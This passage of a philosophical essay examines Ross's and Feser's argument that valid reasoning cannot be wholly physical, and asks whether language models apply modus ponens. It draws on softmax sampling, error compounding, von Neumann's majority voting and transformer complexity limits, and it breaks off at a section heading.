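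One could also reject premise 3 and say that the conductor follows both rules. It would then be true both that eleven pulses ought to come out and that none ought to. Ramos-Díaz calls this absurd, and it is, if both rules belong to the conductor in the same respect. A physicalist would do better to say that the conductor computes identity under one interpretation and quidentity under another. That is consistent with premise 3, and many engineers would probably accept it. But the physicalist then has to give up the idea that a machine follows a rule independently of anyone's interpretation. If brains are physical, the same applies to people, and it is no longer clear who does the interpreting.

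That leaves premise 1, which an eliminativist rejects by denying that there are any logical or mathematical rules for a mechanism to realise. Ramos-Díaz objects that science would then be impossible to explain, and that the denial undermines itself because the eliminativist presents it as the conclusion of a valid argument. A physicalist can instead accept that the rules exist but deny that any physical thing, including a human being, realises one of them exactly. On this milder view, the conductor definitely computes the finite table, running up to 10, that identity and quidentity share, and a calculator or a brain computes a much longer table. Such a table is not quite enough for a language model, which sometimes gets short, simple arguments wrong, because we need some standard for calling those entries errors. Ramos-Díaz himself says that the material world only approximates the mathematics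 we apply to it, but he makes an exception for human reasoning. The milder physicalist makes no such exception, so she has to say that when people infer "The tank drains" from two premises about a valve, they too only approximate modus ponens.

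## The argument that valid reasoning cannot be an approximation

In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, Ross (1992) tried to rule out the view that people only approximate modus ponens. He accepted that a physical device can at most simulate the rule, but he thought that reasoning that only came close to modus ponens would not be valid at all. He concluded that, since people do reason validly, their thinking cannot be wholly physical. Ross starts from what validity requires, unlike Ramos-Díaz, whose argument about the conductor starts from what mechanisms can do.

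### What a single valid step requires

Suppose a woman reads that the tank drains if the valve is open, and that the valve is open, and infers that the tank drains. Applied to her, Ross's argument runs as follows:

1. A form of inference is valid only if no case of it leads from truths to a falsehood, including cases that nobody will ever consider.
2. To reason validly on one occasion is to reason in such a form on that occasion.
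3. So her one inference must already be of a valid form. It cannot be unsettled between modus ponens and a rival that agrees with it about this valve but goes wrong elsewhere.
4. No physical process excludes all such rivals, however often it is repeated and however minutely someone describes it.
5. So no physical process is the whole of her inference.

Ross says "the whole" because he allows that thought may need a physical medium, such as speech. *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (Feser, 2013) defends a shorter version of the argument. Its two premises are that all formal thinking, the kind people do in logic and mathematics, is determinate and that no physical process is determinate. Ross believed that all other thinking is determinate too, but admitted that this is harder to show. In a later chapter with the same title as his article, he gave a parallel argument about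 the content of judgments.

Ross uses examples to explain how a single act can have a feature that concerns every possible case. A man who squares 4 is doing something that would work for any other number. If he happens to write down 16 while adding up a bill, he has not squared anything. Ross says that he can conjoin all the sentences in an encyclopedia, because conjoining is the same operation however many sentences there are. He cannot do modus ponens in Portuguese, or with premises too long to remember, but he takes these to be limits on him and not on the form. He calls the array of inputs and outputs "the logical tail of the comet", meaning that it follows from the function but is not the function itself.

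Every valid argument also has some invalid form. The argument about the tank, for instance, has the form "p; q; so r", and so do many invalid arguments. Ross considers this harmless as long as the reasoning also definitely has a valid form.

The second step of Ross's argument is more doubtful than it looks. Suppose the woman would get confused by any conditional with more than ten clauses. Her argument about the tank would still be valid as a set of premises and a conclusion. Ross needs the stronger claim that her reasoning is valid only if what goes on in her settles all the other cases too. He says that otherwise the point of validity would be lost. But if her rule went wrong only on premises far longer than any she could ever encounter, she would lose very little of that point in practice. A person's grasp of a form may still be a matter of degree, even though the form's validity is not.

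### How a machine adds

Ross uses a version of quus that departs from addition only after an adding machine has reached the end of its life. The machine's physical properties are consistent with both this function and addition. He maintains that the indeterminacy is present in each operation, so the machine never adds, however long it runs. In his words, it "adds the way puppets walk". He also compares it to a flight simulator, which gives pilots real training although they never leave the ground. He allows that a machine simulating addition may get sums right more reliably than people do.

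In a footnote, Ross describes a device that fetches a sealed envelope containing the answer from an address and hands it over unopened. Like Blockhead, the device could give every correct answer by looking it up, and most people would probably agree that it does not add. But Ross also says that a machine that carries digits from column to column does not add, and the envelope example gives us no reason to accept that.

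The machine's physical features also cannot make it a simulator of addition rather than of the quus-like function, because its results match both equally well. Ross writes that there is "no doubt" about what the machine is doing, but he also says that we name its operation after what we do because it gets the same results. It seems to simulate addition because people are interested in sums, much as a cabin on hydraulic legs simulates flying because people use it to train pilots.

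### From "indeterminate which" to "none"

Kripke concluded that there is no fact about whether the machine adds. Ross thought Kripke should have concluded that it does not add. Ross argued that if it is indeterminate which of several incompatible functions the machine realises, then it realises none of them, because anything that realises addition must realise it and not an incompatible function.

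This requirement shows only that the machine cannot realise both functions. To conclude that it realises neither, Ross also has to assume that a thing can realise a function only if something settles that it does. By analogy, a boulder on the saddle between two mountains cannot belong to both, and perhaps nothing settles which one it belongs to, but it would be hasty to conclude that it belongs to neither.

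Philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases. According to supervaluationists, a statement is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. If every acceptable boundary puts the boulder on one mountain or the other, then it is definitely on one of them, even though there is no particular mountain it is definitely on. On this view, Ross's step does not follow. Calosi and Wilson (2021), in *Quantum indeterminacy and the double-slit experiment*, prefer an account based on determinables, which are general properties, such as being coloured, that have more specific versions, such as being red. On such an account, something can have a general property without having any one specific version of it. A calculator might then have the general property of giving sums up to a certain size without realising any single function. That would be closer to what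 Ross says, but he gives no argument for treating machines in this way.

His conclusion about people does not depend on the step. It requires only that people definitely add and physical devices do not definitely add, and Kripke's weaker claim about machines is enough for that. The step does matter for language models. Someone who agrees with Kripke should say that there is no fact about whether a model applies modus ponens, not that it definitely fails to.

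### Adding badly and not adding

Ross distinguishes adding incorrectly from doing something else, such as guessing or estimating. If Smith forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19, she is still adding, but incorrectly. If she had answered 38 because it is her lucky number, she would have been right without adding. Ross says a person can show that she can add even by making a mistake, and that correct answers do not always show whether she can.

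We need some such distinction, since otherwise nobody who ever made a mistake could have mastered a rule. But Ross explains the ability by saying that someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 if she had added 22 and 22 and made no mistakes. Kripke found the same proviso about mistakes circular in the case of machines. Ross avoids this circularity because he doesn't claim to explain the ability in physical terms, but he doesn't explain why 28 is a mistake in adding rather than the correct result of another rule.

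He also says that "following a routine or algorithm" is not adding, because he takes adding to be a form of understanding. By that standard, a child who has learned column addition by rote does not add, and perhaps neither does an accountant who is working mechanically. His argument can therefore rely on much less human arithmetic than he suggests when he asks whether anyone doubts that we can square numbers.

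Feser tries to explain what the understanding consists of. Kripke's sceptic doubted that a person's behaviour, mental images or feelings could fix what she means. Feser agrees about images and feelings, because the Aristotelian tradition to which he and Ross belong treats them as bodily. He thinks concepts are different, because anyone can understand how a figure with 1,000 sides differs from one with 1,002, but nobody can form clearly distinct mental pictures of the two.

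Feser adds a distinction between two kinds of sign, taken from the philosophers Francis Parker and Henry Veatch. Smoke can be a sign of fire, but it is also something in its own right, so we can ask what it signifies. A concept, on their view, has no nature apart from being about what it is about, so the sceptic has nothing to reinterpret. Feser argues that signs of this second kind must exist, because otherwise we could explain each sign only by another sign, and the explanation would never end.

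This describes what would stop the sceptic but doesn't explain how anything can be such a sign. Kripke complains that basic facts about meaning are mysterious, and Feser answers that a mystery is better than an incoherent position. His answer therefore depends heavily on whether his opponents' position is incoherent.

### Whether the denial defeats itself

An opponent may say that people, too, only simulate addition and modus ponens. Ross rejects this reply, and Feser develops his reasons into four objections. First, it is wildly implausible that nobody has ever added. Second, logic and mathematics presuppose that people do add and reason validly, and the natural sciences presuppose logic and mathematics. Third, if nobody reasons validly, neither does the opponent, so he has no good argument for his view. Fourth, to deny that people add, he must grasp exactly what adding would be, and this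 grasp is itself a determinate thought. Ross makes a similar point about error, arguing that someone can wrongly believe he is adding only if he has a clear idea of addition.

Peter Dillard, Ross's main critic, answered the objection about valid argument in *Ross Revisited* (2014), which Feser quotes in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* (2017). Dillard says that a naturalist can state his argument in a formal language, and that whether one sentence in that language follows from others is an objective matter that has nothing to do with determinate facts about human thinking. Feser replies that Ross was instead asking how a thinker could be in contact with such logical facts if nothing settled which form her thoughts had.

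Contact may require less than Feser supposes. An engineer who reads a sum off a calculator has good reason to believe it, even though Ross thinks the calculator only simulates addition. Even if her trust ultimately rests on people who really add, as Feser could say, she needs them only to get sums right, and on Ross's own account a simulator may do that better. If simulated addition can justify believing a sum, simulated modus ponens might justify believing a conclusion, including the conclusion that people only simulate valid reasoning.

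The objection about grasping addition is more difficult. Robert Pasnau has accused Thomas Aquinas of a "content fallacy", that of confusing what a thought is like with what it is about. A thought about a red sports car is not red, and similarly a thought about a determinate function need not be determinate. Feser answers that Ross attributes determinacy to the thought itself as well as to its object, so he does not infer one from the other. That clears Ross of the fallacy, but he still needs a reason to believe that the thought is determinate. His reason is that nobody could deny that people add unless such thoughts were determinate.

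The denial does not seem to require a thought that excludes every rival. Suppose a physicalist says that nobody performs addition to the exclusion of all its rivals, and nothing settles whether by "addition" she means addition or some function that differs from it only for numbers too large for anyone to grasp. She believes the same about each of these functions, so if her view is right, her sentence is true whichever one she means. She can therefore make a true denial without singling out one function, just as we can truly say that the boulder is on one mountain or the other without settling which.

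Ross also says that her judgment, as a denial, must be as definite in form as any sum. The same answer applies. An operation that differs from negation only in sentences too long to read gives the same result as negation for her sentence, which is short.

The philosopher John Searle, whom Feser cites, objects that Quine cannot set up his puzzle unless we understand the difference between meaning rabbit and meaning undetached rabbit part. Feser says something similar about adding and quadding. The physicalist can accept that she understands the difference between addition and quus, since they give different answers to 68 + 57 and she can work out both, but on her view she cannot single out addition from all its rivals at once. Ross could insist that the phrase "all its rivals" expresses a determinate thought, but she can treat that phrase the same way she treats "addition". She has to be unusually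 modest about what she means, which many people will find hard to accept, but she does not appear to contradict herself.

The view might be true even if nobody could state it coherently. Before there were any speakers, it was true that nobody was speaking, although nobody could have said so. Feser comes close to admitting this when he says that even if nobody reasoned validly, we could never be justified in believing it.

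### Dillard on mitosis and on puzzled looks

Dillard had already raised two objections to Ross in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011). One, as Feser reports it, is that Ross shows only that we cannot tell from the physical evidence which function someone is thinking in, and there might still be a physical fact about it. Some of Ross's wording suggests this reading, since he writes of the "discriminable features" of a process and of predicates that are equally "empirically adequate". But he also says explicitly that the indeterminacy is physical and logical, "not just" a matter of knowledge.

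Dillard later supported the objection with an example from biology. In mitosis, a cell divides into cells whose nuclei have the same chromosomes as the parent. In "schmitosis", the same thing happens for an enormous number of divisions, after which the new nuclei have entirely different chromosomes. Everything cells have done so far fits both descriptions. People do not conclude from this that there is no fact about whether a cell is undergoing mitosis, or that the process is partly non-physical. Dillard concludes that mitosis may be physical even if it does not reduce to lower-level physical facts, and that the same may be true of thinking.

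Feser accepts this about mitosis, at least for the sake of argument. He replies that Dillard confuses being irreducible with being indeterminate, and that cell division is not a proper parallel to thought because it has no meaning. The second reply weakens Ross's case. Ross claimed that every physical process satisfies incompatible functions equally well, and he applied this to falling bodies, which have no meaning either. If a cell can definitely be undergoing mitosis, some physical processes exclude a quus-like rival, and we need to know why a process of inference could not.

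Ross's article suggests a better reply. He accepts that nature contains real structures, such as benzene rings, but says that describing them includes saying what they are made of, whereas modus ponens is the same in any material. Mitosis could be such a structure, and a trained network might likewise have a real structure by which it infers that the tank drains. Ross would have to accept that structure but deny that it amounts to modus ponens, because on his view rival functions fit it equally well once we describe it apart from its material. Whether they do is a question about natural properties, on which physicalists and their critics already disagree.

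Dillard also argued in 2011 that an and-gate and an or-gate, small circuits used to build computers, are determinately different. Feser replies with Kripke's point about malfunction: a circuit that seems to be one type of gate might be a faulty gate of another type. Brian Leftow suggested that facts about a person's brain and its physical surroundings together might settle what the brain alone does not. Feser answers that we can treat the brain and the whole universe around it as one large machine and still ask whether its next output is a malfunction.

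Dillard also suggests that a naturalist can do without determinate thoughts and say that a person means something, in a minimal sense, as long as her words do not provoke "bizarreness reactions", such as blank stares or rolled eyes. Feser objects that such reactions are a poor guide to validity. Beginners in logic find this valid argument bizarre: either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue; 2 + 2 is not 5; therefore, the sky is blue. Many of them nod at an argument that affirms the consequent: when it rains, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; therefore, it is raining. Feser also says that the stares and nods need interpreting as much as the words do.

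The objection about beginners doesn't depend on Ross's view of the mind, and it affects how we should judge language models. If people accept a plausible fallacy, training a model on the answers they prefer may reward the fallacy, so a lack of complaints from users is weak evidence that the model reasons validly. A naturalist could appeal instead to the reactions of trained logicians, who would reject the fallacy. Feser would reply that affirming the consequent would be invalid even if every logician came to accept it.

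### Hilda and the need for pure forms

Feser also answered the physicist Robert Oerter, who accused Ross of inconsistency. Oerter imagined a woman called Hilda who can add, and claimed that Ross's reasons for concluding that a computer cannot add apply equally to her, so Ross should conclude that she cannot add either. Feser replied that this follows only if Hilda is purely physical, as both sides agree the computer is. Whether she is purely physical is the point in dispute. Ross starts from the premise that she engages in formal thinking and infers that she is not purely physical.

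Feser is right that Ross does not contradict himself. But the example shows that an observer has access to little of Ross's evidence. Everything an observer could record about Hilda's answers fits a quus-like function as well as the computer's answers do. If she says she is certain she is adding, a language model can print the same sentence. Dillard objected that if thinking is immaterial, we can never know what other people mean. Feser rightly points out that materialists also have to explain how we know other minds. But Ross needs an answer more urgently than someone who treats people and machines alike, because he claims to know that people add and machines do not.

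Richard Wein, in a guest post on Oerter's blog, questioned whether thinking involves what Ross calls "pure forms". Wein holds that unconscious physical processes produce the sentences people write, speak and consciously think, and that Ross never shows they could not. Ross anticipated this objection and answered that without pure forms, people would only simulate squaring. Wein considers this distinction empty. If "really squaring" just means squaring with a pure form, Ross has only restated his claim, and if it means more, he has not argued that people without pure forms fail to do it.

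Wein also doubts that a fallible process could have the form of a mathematical function. He thinks Ross wrongly transfers the exactness of abstract facts to people's thinking about them. If a calculator cannot represent numbers large enough for addition and a quus-like function to differ, it gives the right answers for both. Wein says that it therefore realises both functions in one sense, but that nothing of substance follows from this.

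Ross could agree that the calculator matches both functions but deny that this is enough for validity. He would ask in what sense someone reasons validly if she matches both modus ponens and a rule that sometimes leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Wein could say that her conclusions follow from her premises in every case she will ever meet. That is enough for most purposes. Ross wants a further guarantee that her reasoning could not have led her from true premises to a false conclusion in any other case. Apart from the charge of self-defeat, his main reason for thinking that people have this guarantee is that they feel certain they do.

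### A model that never erred

Ross wrote about adding machines and computers, but his argument applies equally to language models. Imagine a model that drew the right conclusion from every pair of modus ponens premises that fitted into its memory, for as long as it ran. According to Ross, it would still only simulate modus ponens, as would a model that got half of them wrong. Test scores are therefore not evidence for or against his argument. A model's mistakes could support only a separate argument about performance, and its correct proofs do not contradict his premises. Studies of a model's internal workings would not settle the matter either, since Ross says the indeterminacy remains no matter how precisely we describe a mechanism.

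This does not refute Ross, because his premises did not predict what machines would do, but it does make his verdict uninformative about how machines differ. In his sense, a model that guesses and a model with a general mechanism for conditionals both simulate reasoning, though the difference would matter a great deal to an engineer who had to rely on one of them. On Ross's view, a person could also read a valid argument in either model's output and validly infer the conclusion from it herself.

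Someone who accepts his first premise, that valid reasoning must have a determinate form, without accepting that physical processes lack one, should still conclude that producing the same results as valid reasoning is not enough to count as reasoning validly, for a model or for a person. Whether a model reasons validly would depend on whether something such as its mechanism or training determines that it applies modus ponens rather than a rival rule. The model could make mistakes and still be applying modus ponens, because a system can apply a rule badly.

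She should ask the same about people. If she believes that people are wholly physical and reason validly, she must accept that physical facts can determine which form an inference has. She then has no general reason to deny that such facts could do the same for a network, although a particular network may lack the right ones. If Ross also persuades her that physical facts cannot do this, she can agree with him that human thinking is partly immaterial. Otherwise she must say that nobody reasons validly in his sense, and she needs another way to describe the difference between a careful logician and a student who affirms the consequent, since both would only be approximating the rule.

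## What it means for a model's inference to be approximately valid

Ross denies that validity has degrees, but that claim is about forms of argument. A system that draws inferences can still match a valid form in more or fewer cases, and in that sense be approximately valid. But it can fall short of modus ponens in at least four ways, which have very different implications for whether it applies the rule.

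Four hypothetical models complete arguments like the one about the tank. The first draws a wrong conclusion about once in 1,000 attempts, with no pattern in the arguments it gets wrong. The second is always right when it chains fewer than fifty conditionals, but unreliable with fifty or more. The third always follows the copying rule, which does not use the second premise. The fourth applies modus ponens, but something occasionally interferes before it outputs the conclusion.

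These descriptions can overlap. A chance of error at each step and a limit on length are facts about a model's output. Following a different rule exactly and following the right rule with random errors are explanations of that output, and both can lead to the same score. Suppose a test contains 1,000 arguments, and in one of them the second premise is "The valve is shut". The copying rule gets 999 right, and so does a model that applies modus ponens but makes one random error.

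### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, her knowledge of a language, from her performance, what she says on an occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence still knows its grammar. By analogy, a model that applies modus ponens noisily is competent at modus ponens, even though it sometimes performs badly. The copying model performs perfectly, but it is competent at copying rather than at modus ponens.

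Repeating a test is the simplest way to tell random errors from systematic ones. A model whose errors come from random noise will usually get an argument right on the next attempt after getting it wrong. The copying model will write "the tank drains" every time someone tells it that the valve is shut, and it will make errors only where copying and modus ponens give different answers.

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) pointed out that if a component with two possible outputs errs more than half the time, it is computing the opposite function with a smaller error rate. By his convention, each component computes the function it performs most often. This convention doesn't determine whether someone who has only added small numbers is computing addition or quus, because her answers have matched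 both equally often.

However, regular errors do not always come from a different rule. Smith forgets to carry every time, and a model's stored knowledge that closed valves stop tanks from draining may override a general mechanism whenever an argument contradicts that knowledge. To call this interference, an investigator needs evidence that the mechanism works when nothing interferes. She could replace "valve" and "tank" with invented words. If the model then draws the right conclusions, associations about plumbing cannot be producing them. She could also let the model write out intermediate steps, or look for the mechanism inside the network. These tests rule out specific alternatives, such as the copying rule, but they cannot rule out every function that differs from modus ponens only on arguments nobody will ever try.

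### The probability that never reaches zero

People often say that language models can only approximate valid inference because they deal in probabilities. The formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities is called softmax. If z(i) is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so every token keeps some probability, however badly it fits. Suppose that only "drains" and "fills" are in competition after "So the tank", that "drains" scores 8 points higher, and that the temperature is 1. The probability of "fills" is then 1/(1 + e⁸), or about 0.03%. A model that samples would write it about once in 3,000 attempts. At a temperature of 2, the effective gap shrinks to 4 and the probability rises to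 1.8%.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that the network's computation is deterministic and that chance enters only when the system samples a token. Some procedures discard all but the most probable tokens before sampling. Greedy decoding removes chance altogether by always choosing the token with the highest score. "Fills" would appear every time if it had the highest score, but never if another token scored higher, whether its probability was 0.03% or 49%.

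So whether the system is approximate depends on what we count as the system. The network with a sampler gets this argument wrong once in 3,000 attempts, while the same network with greedy decoding always gets it right. The network alone produces only a list of probabilities, so there is no conclusion that could be invalid. A user who only has access to a product that samples can reasonably complain about its errors. But the small probability of "fills" is no evidence that the network lacks a mechanism for modus ponens, since a network with one would still have to pass its result through the softmax.

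### Varying outputs and indeterminate meanings

In practice, even greedy decoding can give different answers to the same input. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In an example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

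Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025), in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, attribute the variation to this effect combined with the arbitrary order in which parallel hardware carries out its operations. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that attributes most of the variation to changes in batch size. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number in each batch varies with the load. The company published code to address this. On either account, rounding is unlikely to close a gap of 8 points between two tokens, but it can decide a near tie, and one different token may change the rest of the text.

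This variation is a separate issue from whether a model's words have a definite meaning, although Karelin and colleagues connect the two. Even if engineers made every answer repeat exactly, there could still be no fact about which of two rules the model's "if" expressed. A student who tosses a coin to choose between writing "The tank drains" and "The tank fills" is unpredictable, but she means something definite by whichever sentence she writes.

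### Errors in a long chain

A small chance of error at each step matters more when a conclusion depends on many steps. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to calculate the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to s, which is ln s / ln p steps. The table applies both formulas to four error rates.

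| Error rate per step | Chance that 1,000 steps all succeed | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 6,931 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 69,314 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, but it lets the model take about ten times as many steps, on average, before its first error. To complete 1,000 steps without a mistake 99% of the time, a model can make only about one error in 100,000 steps.

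The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that real models' accuracy changes over the course of a long task and that they sometimes correct their mistakes. If line 400 of a proof does not follow from the lines before it and the model does not correct it, the proof is invalid, even if the 600 lines after it all follow from line 400 by modus ponens.

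A model that completes only 37% of such proofs may therefore be applying the right rule at 999 steps in every 1,000. A failed proof is poor evidence about how the model takes a single step. Similarly, we would still say a bookkeeper was adding if she got one column in a thousand wrong, even though her total would be incorrect.

### Exact results from unreliable parts

Calculators also consist of imperfect parts. The voltages in a digital circuit drift with temperature and pick up interference, so no wire carries exactly the voltage its designer intended. Designers handle this with thresholds. Suppose a component treats anything below 1 volt as 0 and anything above 2 volts as 1, and sends out close to 0 volts or close to 3. If 2.6 volts arrive where there should be 3, the component still reads a 1 and sends out close to 3 volts, which removes the disturbance before it can grow over later stages.

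Something similar happens when a language model chooses a token. The scores inside the network vary continuously, but the text fed back into it contains the word "drains", not a blend of 97% "drains" and 3% "fills". Small disturbances in the scores don't change the text as long as the model still chooses the right token, but if it chooses a wrong one, that token is added to the text just as exactly.

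Thresholds do not help when a component gives a clear but wrong signal. Von Neumann's remedy was to run several copies and take a majority vote. If three copies each err with probability η, independently of one another, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do. The probability is

3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³.

For an error rate of 1%, this comes to 0.0298%, or about 0.03%.

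The device that counts the votes can fail too. Von Neumann showed that if it errs with probability ε and each of the three copies errs with probability η, the final error rate is ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). If the counter and the copies are each wrong 1% of the time, the final error rate is about 1.03%, slightly worse than a single copy's. In a network built entirely from such counters, repeated voting can keep errors under control only if each counter errs less than one time in six. Otherwise the outputs drift towards being right half the time, which von Neumann called irrelevancy. He avoided the limit set by the last counter's error rate by sending each signal along a large bundle of lines and treating it as positive if nearly all of them were active. Further components restored the bundle whenever the proportion slipped.

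Voting can remove noise only if the copies fail independently. If they share a wrong rule, voting makes the wrong answer more certain. For example, three machines that compute quus will all output 5 for 68 + 57.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied von Neumann's idea to a language model. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1), and a single wrong move counted as failure.

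The system gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write a long chain of thought before answering. The call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because both problems tended to accompany confused reasoning. It kept generating answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next call. It completed the puzzle without an error.

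If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins by a margin of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a margin of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 99.9%. A task a thousand times longer would need a margin of only four for the same chance of success.

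That calculation again assumes independent errors, which Meyerson and colleagues tested. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, the model got no step wrong both times. It therefore doesn't fail on the same steps every time, but a run with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 contains only about ten mistakes, so the test could easily have missed a weaker tendency to repeat them. The full puzzle was a better test. When the software accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected by chance. Discarding such answers reduced the number, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting. The model's errors thus looked random on most steps, but on a few it tended to repeat the wrong move. If it had chosen the wrong move more than half the time on one of those steps, adding votes would have made that move more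 likely to win.

The experiment tested only whether the model could execute a strategy that the researchers supplied. They also divided the task into steps so small that the model's most likely answer to each was correct, which nobody knows how to do for an arbitrary proof. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. Still, the result refutes the idea that a process built from fallible inferences must break down over a million steps. The reliability came from the whole system, including the ordinary software that counts the votes, rather than from any improvement in the model.

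### What one pass through the layers can compute

Some of a model's limits would remain even if it made no random errors. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. A longer input gives each layer more to process in parallel but doesn't add layers, so only a limited number of operations can build on one another before the model produces the next token.

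*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes this limit in terms of circuits. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits that have a fixed depth, a size that grows at most polynomially with the input's length, and gates for "and", "or", "not" and majority. Deciding whether a set of Horn clauses is consistent is probably outside TC⁰. Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time translates into this one, so if it were in TC⁰, all of them would be. Horn clauses include plain facts, conditionals such as "if p and q, then r", and statements that certain sentences are not all true. One can check their consistency by applying modus ponens repeatedly until a contradiction appears or nothing new follows.

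Intermediate steps raise the limit because each token the model writes becomes input for another pass. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the length n of the input:

- With a number of steps proportional to log n, a transformer gains little. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a later result that softmax transformers with this many steps remain within TC⁰.
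- With a number proportional to n, it can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of a limited number of states.
- With a number that grows as a power of n, it can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

These results assume that the network calculates with a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the length. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that with a constant number of bits, a transformer without intermediate steps drops to a weaker class that lacks majority gates. The proofs of what intermediate steps add also idealise attention by dividing it equally among only the best-matching tokens, and they slightly change how each layer rescales its input. A 2026 result, which needs less idealisation, shows that softmax transformers with unlimited steps can simulate any Turing machine. The limits on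 a single pass depend on unproved conjectures, since nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The positive results establish only that suitable weights exist, so training may not find them.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, asked what a trained transformer can do without its chain of thought. One of their tasks gives the model a series of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60, and asks for the overall result. If TC⁰ is as limited as most theorists believe, no single pass can do better than guessing once the series is long enough. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement solved every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers erased what these models had written, accuracy fell to chance, or one in 60. Models trained to answer without intermediate steps did well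 on short series, but their accuracy collapsed at a length that increased with the number of layers. The length they could track levelled off at a value that also depended on the number of layers. These models seem more likely to have applied the right operation until the series exceeded their capacity than to have applied a different one, although a network could also handle short series by some shortcut.

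Attention sets another limit on length, because a transformer also uses softmax to decide how much weight each earlier token gets. Suppose the token carrying the relevant premise scores 8 points more than every other token. It receives 99.7% of the weight in a text of 10 tokens, 75% in a text of 1,000 and only 3% in a text of 100,000. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that the weight must spread out like this as the text grows if the input comes from a finite vocabulary and each token can attend to the whole text. The proof assumes that the scores stay within fixed bounds, so a design that keeps softmax can avoid the problem only by letting the scores grow with the text. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) examines a replacement for softmax that can keep the same pattern of attention at any length, so the limit comes from softmax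 and not from attention in general.

These limits restrict how many dependent inferences a transformer can make before it writes anything, and how well it can find a premise in a long text. They don't prevent it from applying modus ponens to two short premises. Tests of actual models show where accuracy falls as arguments get longer.

### Which approximations count against a rule

Only exactly executing a different rule directly contradicts the claim that a model instantiates modus ponens. A model that follows the copying rule does not apply modus ponens, even if the two rules agree on 999 arguments in 1,000. Nor does a model that relies on many associations about familiar things, which may score well only because most test questions are about familiar things.

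Noisy execution presupposes a rule for the noise to disturb, so it is compatible with the claim that a system applies a rule of inference. Calculators make errors of this kind when a stray particle flips a bit, and people make them when they are tired. But if the noise is so severe that the output hardly depends on the premises, a condition von Neumann would have called irrelevancy, there is little reason left to say that the system applies any rule of inference.

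Every physical reasoner also has a limit on the length of the problems it can handle. Calculators run out of digits and people run out of memory, so a limit alone doesn't show that models only simulate a rule that people and calculators instantiate. That depends on the cause of the limit. A model that handles chains of up to fifty conditionals because it has memorised what to write for each length isn't applying modus ponens even to the short chains. If the model instead uses the same mechanism at every length until its attention becomes too diffuse, it resembles a person adding long numbers in her head.

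An error rate is the least informative evidence about how a model reasons, because noise, interference and a different rule can all produce the same rate. Kripke would add that calling an error noise already assumes a rule the system was supposed to follow. That objection also applies to calculators, and to people if they are wholly physical. Anyone willing to say that a calculator adds and sometimes malfunctions can apply the same standards to a network.

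By those standards, the answer may differ from one inference to the next. A model could use a general mechanism for invented words and learned associations for valves. It would then be applying modus ponens when it concluded that the blicket gorps, but only recalling what it had learned about plumbing when it concluded that the tank drains.

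## Whether logical words can have definite meanings when inferences are imperfect

Nobody can teach a child the word "if" by pointing at something, as they can with "valve". Many philosophers therefore hold that "if", "and" and "not" get their meaning from the inferences people make with them. On that view, a model may mean nothing definite by "if" when it applies modus ponens to statements about made-up objects called blickets but relies on associations when it reasons about valves.

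### Rules that define words

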